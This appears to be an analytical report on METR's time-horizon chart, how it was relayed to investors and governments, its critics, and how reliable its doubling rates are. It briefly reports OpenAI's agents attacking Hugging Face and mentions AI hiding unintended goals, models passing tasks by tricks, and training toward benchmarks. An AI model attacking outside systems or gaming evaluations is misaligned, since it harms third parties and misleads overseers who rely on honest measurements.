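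Roose's article is good evidence that investors pay attention to the chart, but he names no investor who bought or sold because of it. The chart also leaves out much of what an investor needs to know, such as whether customers will pay for longer tasks or how much those tasks cost to run. Still, if investors do rely on it, the trend may partly sustain itself, because a rising line attracts money to buy computing power, which is one of the main things that make horizons grow.

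Both companies and investors therefore have a stake in METR's results, so its independence matters. Philanthropies including the Audacious Project fund METR, which accepts computing credits but no money from the companies. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to do safety research at OpenAI. Any pressure toward higher scores could also come from AI safety groups, since long horizons help their case too. METR shares its building with several of these groups, including the AI Futures Project one floor up.

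METR's researchers told Roose that they are not rooting for any outcome. Their estimates of the chance that AI would start improving itself explosively that year ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. METR has also published results that disappointed AI enthusiasts, including a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. But METR needs the companies' cooperation to study what happens inside them, as it did at Anthropic in 2026, and a company that grants access can also limit what METR may publish. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside every company would give METR much better information and make that cooperation more important.

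### Who gains from alarm

Many readers distrust these warnings because the companies profit from them. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a response to the June essay, argues that a pause would be "pretty convenient" for Anthropic, which would keep billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors stopped developing. The blogger adds that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, which now seems quaint. Alberto reported that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of an IPO, though he chose to treat Amodei's worries as sincere. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing.

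It is reasonable to suspect AI companies' motives when they warn about their own products, because a warning that a product is powerful also advertises it. Someone who believes that Claude may soon build its own successor has reason both to fear Anthropic and to buy its shares. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI published its research acceleration report the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down. Strict rules could also suit large companies that can afford to comply with them. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for its own benefit.

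The argument that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic has a weakness, because Anthropic proposed that all developers at or near the frontier stop together, itself included. Anthropic would keep its revenue, but developers further behind could keep working and catch up.

Caution has also held back the companies' work less than it may seem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in August it restricted work on its most powerful model, Astra. According to figures OpenAI published, the computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the restriction, but OpenAI offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

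Companies can reply that they also release numbers that make their models look less impressive. Anthropic disclosed how short most Claude Code runs are and how badly its models did against researchers who were already on the right track. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) said that the company's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they tried without help. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae, that part of the agents' improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers give them. Its researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra.

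These disclosures make it hard to claim that the companies publish only what helps them sell their products. They don't prove the companies are candid, since outsiders can't check most of the internal data, and evidence that people are still in charge may also help a company avoid regulation. The companies' interests are a better reason to doubt how they present the trend than the trend itself, because METR runs the tests and calculates the horizons. But companies that compete for high scores have a reason to train their models on tasks like METR's, which could make horizons rise faster than the models' ability to do other work.

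## How the trend has been presented to governments

METR sent a summary of the trend to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 15, 2025, four days before announcing it publicly. The office was drawing up a national AI Action Plan at the time. The trend has since reached officials through an international scientific report, publications by a British government institute and briefings by advocates. Most of these writers made clear that the trend concerns software or cyber tasks, but they more often left out the success rate, especially in summaries.

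### The first briefings, March 2025

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) gives three reasons to plan ahead: AI systems are getting better at carrying out long tasks independently, they are getting better at AI research, and they may acquire and hide goals that their makers did not intend. On the first point, METR quotes two AI executives, one of whom expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. It then offers its own measurements as "real evidence". Time horizons had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and METR takes the trend to imply that AI could handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts within 5 years".

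The 100-fold figure is cautious, since doubling every seven months multiplies a horizon by about 380 in five years. The forecast is less cautious. In its public announcement, METR predicted that agents would complete "a large fraction of software tasks" that take people days or weeks. In the passage for the White House, it left out the restriction to software, gave the task length as a month, and wrote only of "a given level of reliability", without adding that an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

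METR asked the government for four things:

- help for AI companies in protecting their models from theft
- formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to work independently on long tasks
- plans for mandatory reporting, outside oversight and stronger security, to use "as future circumstances may warrant"
- measurements of how far AI has automated research at the leading companies

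Most of this is preparation and measurement, which suits a forecast that looks five years ahead. METR also warned that AI might pose critical risks to public safety "as soon as this year or next", but it did not derive that date from the trend.

The day after METR's public announcement, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a briefing titled *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025). The group was more careful than METR had been in its submission about what the study had measured. It stated the seven-month doubling time and the 50% success rate, and limited the forecast to software projects. It also acknowledged that unclear goals and the need to coordinate with others might make real work harder for AI.

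The group then wrote that AI able to handle tasks of four hours or more would pose heightened security risks, for example when managing software updates in critical infrastructure. It added that beyond 12 hours, AI might plan and carry out complex actions with little human oversight. The group gave no evidence for these two thresholds, and METR's study does not link any particular horizon to a particular danger. The group concluded that there was an "urgent need for proactive governance". At the seven-month rate, the best models would have needed about two years to go from one hour to 12, but they took one year, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 12 hours in February 2026.

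### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominate an advisory panel. Its writers make no policy recommendations. The first edition appeared in January 2025, but by October Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, so the team began issuing shorter Key Updates.

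Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the best 50% horizon on a set of software and reasoning tasks had risen in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours of human work. They added that similar trends might hold for operating a computer by sight and for self-driving, though the evidence was weaker, and that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low.

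In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an op-ed published the same day, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The two figures differ because they start at different dates, but both imply a doubling time of about four months. The three also went further in the op-ed than in the official text, writing that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau and that policymakers perhaps needed to "brace for impact". They based this mainly on how much models had improved without larger training runs, not on time horizons.

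Four months later, the full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used a slower rate. It reported that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this length had doubled every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The seven-month rate is an average over six years, while the Key Update's figures cover only the latest year.

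The choice of doubling rate makes a large difference by 2030. Elsewhere, the report gives the 80% horizon of the best systems as 25 minutes, which matches models from August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives about nine working days at the start of 2030, while doubling every four months gives more than a year and a half of working time. The report's projection uses only the slower rate.

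The figures were also out of date on publication, because the report covers evidence from before December 2025. It gave the best 50% horizon as just over two hours. By mid-January METR had measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 12-hour model came out in the same month as the report.

In the body of the report, Bengio and colleagues explain that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, that AI does worse as tasks get longer, and that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination of real projects. But on the page of key developments at the front, they write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Officials who read only that page do not learn that "reliably" means an 80% success rate.

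The report also presents four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, developed with the writers:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with errors and much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which leveled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, including some longer tasks | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
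| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. The scenarios cover a much wider range than the confidence interval around METR's forecast because they include the possibility that the trend breaks. If current progress continues, AI can do month-long tasks in the third scenario but only tasks of several days in the report's own extrapolation. One likely reason is that METR's forecast of month-long tasks by about 2030 assumes 50% success, while the extrapolation assumes 80%. The report gives no success rate for the third scenario. On software tasks, the first scenario already looks too low, since METR's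 November 2026 estimate for the best models was about a work week.

The report also contains a rare estimate of how much long horizons would matter. In a pilot study, forecasters judged the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general, at 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects, so even then they thought such a speedup would probably not happen.

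The writers conclude that governments should plan for several outcomes. Officials could underestimate capabilities that are emerging quickly, or overreact to advances that never become useful in practice.

### British ministers and peers

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, summarized two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report includes a version of METR's measure for cyber tasks, which showed that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI gave the measure's 50% success rate in a figure caption and described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. The executive summary omits both details.

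AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It was less careful when it cited METR to say that doubling times in other fields are "similar", because METR's rough estimates for nine other benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months.

The UK government shortened the finding again for the press. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI can complete without human direction as "roughly doubling every eight months". It gives no success rate, so a reader could easily take the duration for how long an AI can work alone. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the report showed how seriously the UK takes responsible development. He used it to defend what the government was already doing, not to announce a law.

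The eight-month doubling time soon proved too long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, and two newer models had already beaten that rate. AISI had reached the 4.7-month estimate internally in February, so for about three months the public had a figure that the government's own specialists knew was out of date.

Peers debated the control of advanced AI on January 8, 2026, three weeks after AISI's report. The House of Lords Library, which briefs them, drew on both the Key Update and AISI's report but quoted no time horizon or doubling time from either. According to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened by saying that the country might have "a window of only, say, five years" to protect itself from superintelligence. Baroness Cass feared it might be shorter. Both relied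 on warnings from scientists and AI executives, and none of the first eight speakers cited a measured rate. Baroness Browning asked what timescale the government was working to, which a doubling time could have helped to answer.

### A direct argument from the chart

In early 2026, Philip Fox wrote the missing briefing for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. He belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, but he wrote the briefing under his own name, so he could say what policymakers should conclude. He told them that if they had time to follow only one indicator, it should arguably be the METR chart.

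Fox explains the 50% and 80% versions. He accepts that METR tests only software tasks, but thinks these might be the most important, because much of AI research is software engineering. That would make the chart an early warning of progress elsewhere. He also warns that METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models well, and advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point.

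The starting point still matters to Fox's forecast. If the trend continues, he expects AI to complete tasks that take people a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. These dates fit METR's long-run line, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above it. Doubling every seven months from that model's 12 hours gives week-long tasks in early 2027, month-long tasks in spring 2028 and year-long tasks in mid-2030. If the horizon instead doubles every 3.5 months, the rate Fox reports for the period since 2024, month-long tasks would arrive in spring 2027. In November 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about a work week, more than a year ahead of his forecast.

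Fox concludes that no government is prepared and that governments should monitor the chart closely, which is a modest request given his warning. He does not say which time horizon should lead a government to act, or how it should act.

### Which caveats survived

| Document | Date | Figure | Success rate named? | Software limit named? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, advice to the White House | March 2025 | Over 100-fold growth in five years; month-long tasks within five more | No | Not in the passage on the trend | Improve security, set standards, prepare to intervene |
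| Center for AI Policy, briefing | March 2025 | Doubling every seven months | Yes, 50% | Yes | Govern urgently |
| Bengio and colleagues, Key Update | October 2025 | 18 minutes to over two hours in a year | Yes, 50% | Yes, software and reasoning | No recommendation |
| Bengio and colleagues, op-ed | October 2025 | 40 minutes to over two hours, January to August | Yes, 50% | Yes, software and related research | Build the capacity to evaluate and govern AI |
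| AISI, trends report | December 2025 | Doubling every eight months | Yes, 50%, in a caption | Yes, cyber tasks | Not a forecast |
| UK government, press release | December 2025 | Doubling every eight months | No | Yes, "some cyber tasks" | Current approach is responsible |
| Bengio and colleagues, full report | February 2026 | Doubling every seven months; days-long tasks by 2030 | Yes, 80%, but not on the opening page | Yes | Plan for several scenarios |
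| Fox, explainer | Early 2026 | Doubling every seven months, or 3.5 since 2024 | Yes, 50% and 80% | Yes | Monitor closely; governments are unprepared |

Caveats were lost mostly when somebody shortened a text. The clearest case is AISI's figure. The body of the report gave its success rate and described it as an upper bound, but the summary and press release left out both qualifications, and the briefing for peers omitted the figure altogether. Only some of the omissions made AI look more alarming. Leaving out the 50% success rate makes the models seem more dependable than they are, but leaving out "upper bound" or quoting only the long-run rate makes progress seem slower. Officials who relied on these documents would probably have overestimated how reliable AI was and underestimated how fast it was improving.

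### Using a rate to time a law

Officials have a good reason to want the figure despite these problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence of harm. That evidence comes slowly because people first have to be harmed, and then researchers have to collect and study the cases. A time horizon is available as soon as METR has tested a model. Officials who know how fast time horizons are growing can estimate what AI will be able to do when a law takes effect, and write the law for that rather than for the models that existed when drafting began.

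AI systems can improve a lot while a government is preparing a law, as happened in Britain. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. According to the Lords Library, the government had published no bill by January 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering action in specific areas instead of one large law. Between autumn 2024 and January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured rose from 18 minutes to about five hours.

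If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, time horizons will grow about 11-fold in that time if they double every seven months, and 64-fold if they double every four. At either rate, rules written around today's models will be out of date when they take effect. Lawmakers could instead attach duties to measured capabilities, as METR suggested to the White House, and schedule regular reviews. They would need something other than the growth rate to decide where to set the thresholds.

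Rapid progress in AI also does not mean that AI changes society at the same speed. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Rules for AI in hospitals can therefore follow a slower timetable than rules for AI companies' internal use of new models, which can begin at once.

By autumn 2026, lawmakers also had an actual incident to examine. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on September 30 about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, wider patterns of risk from AI agents, and how to anticipate the next incident.

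## Critics of the chart and the reply of its authors

A person can distrust METR's chart and still accept that AI is improving quickly. The chart's best-known critics argue that METR's measurements are too flawed to show how fast AI is improving, or that human working time is the wrong way to measure its progress. METR's researchers accept many of these criticisms but stand by the growth rate the chart shows.

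### Witkin on the tasks and the human times

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". He objects first to the tasks, which he calls contrived. METR's researchers had rated every task longer than a minute on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether it was new to the person doing it or had to share a limited resource. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Since those tasks are the most like real work, he thinks that should have been METR's headline result.

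Even the messier half of the tasks is fairly tidy. As Second Thoughts noted, the average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR's researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. But although models did worse on messy tasks, METR reported that on tasks under an hour, their success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on messy and tidy tasks alike. The best models must therefore have passed 30% on the messy ones, so Witkin's 30% ceiling can't apply to short tasks.

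Witkin thinks the human times are a worse problem, because they set the chart's scale. METR timed 140 engineers for its main task set and found most of them through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calculates that the study had about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. He thinks so small a group from one social circle can't represent all software engineers, let alone "humans", the word METR used in its announcement.

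METR also paid these engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. It offered one bonus for finishing a task and another for being the fastest, but Witkin thinks the average person had too little chance of winning the second to hurry. A hypothetical case suggests that the incentive to work slowly was weaker than he implies. On a task that takes people four hours on average, an engineer on $75 an hour would earn an extra $75 by taking an hour longer and an extra $300 by being the fastest. Taking the extra hour would earn more only if it cut the engineer's chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. METR also encouraged people to abandon tasks they might not finish, which makes the recorded times shorter.

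Witkin's stronger evidence that the times are too long comes from METR's appendix. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On five real problems from METR's own code, hired engineers took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Witkin argues that if an expert can do an outsider's five-hour task in one hour, a five-hour horizon misleads anyone who wants to know whether AI can replace the expert.

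METR compares models with outsiders because a model also starts without background knowledge. On the same five problems, the models did about as well as the outsiders' times predicted. The difference between outsiders and people who know the code still matters to an employer. Measured in the time of someone who knows the code, horizons would be five to 18 times shorter. They would reach any given length 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, or 16 to 29 months at the seven-month doubling rate, though this estimate rests on only five problems.

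Models may also have seen some of the answers during training. METR acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of the study's tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the study's 46 task families and found that 11 had public solutions and ten more had public tasks without solutions. A model could have memorized these 21 families, but nobody has shown how much any model did. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related worry that a company could train its models toward METR's tasks, even by accident, because the tasks' topics are public. Its author calls the time horizon an excellent idea but objects to what people infer from it.

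### Whether the errors cancel out

Defenders of the chart often reply that the human times may all be wrong by the same factor, which would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. An expert can't do a three-second task much faster than anyone else, but might do an eight-hour one far faster than METR's engineers did. In that case, the true horizons have grown more slowly than the measured ones.

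The size of this effect depends on the period. If METR's times were right for tasks of a few seconds but five times too long for tasks of an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be about 12 minutes instead of an hour. From GPT-2's two seconds, the horizon would have doubled 8.5 times in six years instead of 10.8, so the doubling time would be about 8.5 months instead of 6.7.

The same error could account for all of the acceleration seen over a single year. The best horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. If the one-hour figure were right but the 12-hour figure were five times too high, the horizon would have risen only to 2.4 hours, doubling every 9.5 months.

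Thomas Kwa, the study's first author, argues in his January 2026 note for METR that errors related to task length would hardly change the long-run rate, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. But he also passes on a point from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. Witkin's objection is therefore weak against the seven-month rate and much stronger against the four-month rate, on which the most urgent forecasts depend.

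Witkin also complains that the shaded band around METR's line leaves out uncertainty in the human times. He is right about the band, but he overlooks a separate test in which METR multiplied each task length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, and found that the forecast barely changed. However, that test can't detect a bias shared by all the engineers, which is Witkin's main concern.

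### Marcus and Davis on human time as a yardstick

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more basic objection in their 2025 post *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised METR's tasks as diverse, challenging and carefully built, but objected to measuring difficulty by how long the tasks take humans. They also wrote that most of the tasks were unpublished, which is hard to reconcile with Witkin's count.

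How long a task takes a person depends on many things besides how hard it is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer, and answering a question takes longer if the reader doesn't know the subject. Marcus and Davis thought that someone could assemble two sets of these tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then be an arbitrary result of METR's choice of tasks. They also asked where songwriting belongs on the task-length axis, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

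On METR's tasks, human time predicts the models' success fairly well. But Marcus and Davis had other collections of tasks in mind, and Kwa's note contains real examples that support their point. When OpenAI tested models on paid software jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model succeeded. On tasks that require operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

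Marcus and Davis then concluded that nobody can meaningfully use the graph to make predictions, which is more than their argument supports. If METR keeps testing models on similar tasks, it can measure how fast they improve at that kind of task, even if the choice of tasks was somewhat arbitrary. Marcus and Davis have a stronger case when they add that nobody can use the graph to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task.

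### What METR wrote in the paper and in public

Marcus and Davis thought the technical paper was, for the most part, responsibly written. They accused METR of dropping its careful qualifications in the blog post and tweets, and suggested that publicists or an AI had written those. This is easy to check because METR published its main forecast in several versions. The table compares the paper as METR first posted it, the blog post, and *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a forum post from the same day by Ben West, one of the paper's two lead authors.

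| Text | Condition | What AI will do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, paper's abstract | "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks" | Automate many software tasks that take people a month | Within five years |
| METR, caption of the paper's main chart | None | Complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks | Under a decade, even with a tenfold measurement error |
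| METR, blog post's summary | None | Complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks | Under five years |
| METR, blog post's conclusion | If the trend lasts to the end of the decade | Carry out month-long projects | End of the decade |
| West, forum post | None | Complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks | Under a decade |

Marcus and Davis were right about the most important qualification. The forecast in the abstract holds only if the results carry over to real software work, and METR left that condition out of its public summary. Later in the paper, the researchers wrote that the differences between their tasks and real ones "cast doubt" on whether the progress would generalize. In the blog post, METR instead described a fairly robust trend on "a metric which matters for real-world impact" and left the word "software" out of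 its conclusion.

The blog post did include other qualifications. METR wrote that the best agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or even reliably do the work of a remote assistant. It added that the trend might change, and that nobody knew how the rapid gains in capability corresponded to real-world effects.

The suggestion about publicists looks wrong. West published the summary under his own name, and the same unconditional forecast appears under the paper's main chart. Witkin quotes a version that METR had updated by December 2025, which extends the forecast to "in under a decade", as in West's post, but does not restore the condition.

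### The charge that the chart became a meme

Witkin says the chart succeeded because it lent "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". Marcus and Davis similarly thought people were repeating what they wanted to believe. The early reactions partly support them. The announcement had 2.8 million views on X within a day, according to a comment under West's post. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called the study probably the most important piece of evidence about when AGI would arrive, and his group had formed most of its views before it saw the chart.

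Witkin also quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2025 that many people first met the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark, so prior belief in the story can't be why those people liked the chart. In any case, the charge explains why few readers checked the method but doesn't show that the method is unsound.

In his April 2026 article on METR, Roose compared the chart to a Rorschach test, in which people see what is already on their minds. Optimists take it as proof that AGI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writes that when a measure becomes a meme, it "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". He still thinks AI's technical progress has been incredible, and he expects a careful reading of the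 chart to disappoint both skeptics and enthusiasts.

### Kwa's reply

Kwa published his note on January 22, 2026, because he often saw people overstate the precision of METR's measurements and draw conclusions that he thought the evidence did not fully support. He covers most of Witkin's and Marcus's objections without naming either critic.

Kwa rejects the idea that a horizon is how long an AI can work alone, along with three other common readings. One is that small differences between models matter. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. It is therefore not worth arguing about whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

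Another misreading is that people can hand an AI any task shorter than its horizon. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and Marcus made reliability his main complaint later that year.

He also denies that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labor. To work out how much faster research would go, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

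Kwa grants that METR had few timed attempts and too few long tasks, and that top engineers would have been faster than the people it hired. But he also lists alternative methods that would have made the tasks look longer. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would have added about 25% to the times, and counting failed attempts would have added more. So not all of METR's choices favor the models, though Witkin's account might suggest they do.

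Kwa's most serious concession is that AI companies train their models on huge numbers of tasks that a program can grade, the same kind METR uses. To avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which he calls hard. The problem probably grows as companies do more of this training, so it affects the recent rate more than the long-run one.

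He still stands by the long-run slope and the projection of a one-month horizon in 2030. That date now looks too late, the opposite of the error the critics would have expected. METR's estimate of about 40 hours in November 2026 is two doublings short of a working month, so even at seven months per doubling the best models would reach that length in early 2028. This doesn't refute Witkin, who distrusts the measurements themselves.

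In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's researchers told the magazine that hype would strip out their caveats and that they expected the trend to hold. Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's authors, said people were "reading too much into the graph", as Thompson reports. Hype explains only part of this misreading, since METR had left the main condition out of its own summary. Progress has been faster than the trend so far, at least on METR's tasks.

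### What remains in dispute

Both camps accept that the horizon of any single model is a rough figure and that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They also agree that the chart can't predict how many jobs AI will replace. They still disagree about several things:

- **The recent rate.** Witkin thinks errors in the human times distort the slope, while Kwa thinks they matter little over the long run and is less sure about 2025. METR could settle much of this by timing specialists on its longest tasks.
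- **The yardstick.** Marcus and Davis think human time is too arbitrary to support any forecast. Kwa defends it for software and research tasks and accepts that it fails elsewhere.
- **The blame for misreadings.** METR's researchers point to hype, and the critics point to METR's own announcement.
- **The value of a flawed chart.** Witkin advises researchers to cut their losses and look for better information. A reader replied under his article that the chart clearly contains some signal, so the useful question is how far it should change anyone's mind. The reader also urged him to turn his objections into predictions that METR or another group could test.

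Witkin himself calls the other benchmarks that AI researchers rely on "even more compromised than METR's", so anyone who followed his advice would have to forecast AI progress with worse data until somebody collected better data.

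## Whether the doubling rate is reliably measured

METR can be wrong about a single model's horizon by a factor of two or more and still have the doubling time about right. Most of its measurement errors raise or lower the horizons of old and new models together, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. A few errors mainly affect the newest models, though, so METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are less certain than its average of seven months since 2019.

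### The rates METR has published

| Date | Doubling time | Models and tasks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 212 days (171 to 249) | 11 leading models from 2019 to early 2025, on the 170 tasks of TH1 |
| January 2026 | 196 days | The 228 tasks of TH1.1, plus old TH1 scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| January 2026 | 131 days (107 to 161) | Models since 2023, on TH1.1 |
| January 2026 | 89 days, with no interval | Models since 2024, on TH1.1 |
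| March 2026 | Slightly longer for recent years, as recent horizons fell by up to 20% | TH1.1, after METR fixed an error in its curve fitting |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | TH1.1 and TH2 |

In January 2026, METR introduced a revised task set, TH1.1, adding 73 tasks to the original set, removing 15 and changing 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let a model pass by a trick instead of doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

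For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. Both figures cover largely the same models, so the difference comes mostly from the tasks. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the recent doubling time by about a fifth. Over two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold at 109 days per doubling and almost 300-fold at 89.

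The November rate also depends on TH2, the task set in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgment.

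METR needed longer tasks because no task in TH1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so a 40-hour horizon would be an extrapolation. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for the original study, timing one engineer's attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $2,000 to $4,000, and each task needs several successful attempts. As METR relies more on estimates instead, the times for its longest tasks become less certain.

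Joining two task sets can also distort the trend. If TH2's tasks are easier for AI than TH1.1's tasks of the same length, the line will bend upward where the sets meet, even if models have not started to improve faster.

### How wrong a single horizon can be

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the record that GPT-5.2 had set two months earlier. But as Lee points out, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could put a reasonable lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit.

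Three months later the task set was so close to saturation that METR could give only a lower limit, 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. Beyond that length a better model can add only a handful of successes, so METR can't tell a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. A trend line that includes such models may come out too flat or too steep.

Alexander Barry examined other sources of error in a March 2026 note for METR. METR had just corrected a mistake in its own software, which until March 3 had penalized steep curves when fitting success rates to task lengths. Statisticians use such penalties to keep curves from following noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

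Barry also showed that improving a model's results can shorten its measured horizon. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which keeps it above 50% for longer. When Barry tried other reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

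A handful of tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Opus 4.6 might have seen the answers, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry notes that the model also does very well on similar tasks elsewhere. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%.

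The human times for long tasks are another weak point. METR timed people on only five of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It had timed people on six such tasks in the much smaller original set. Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

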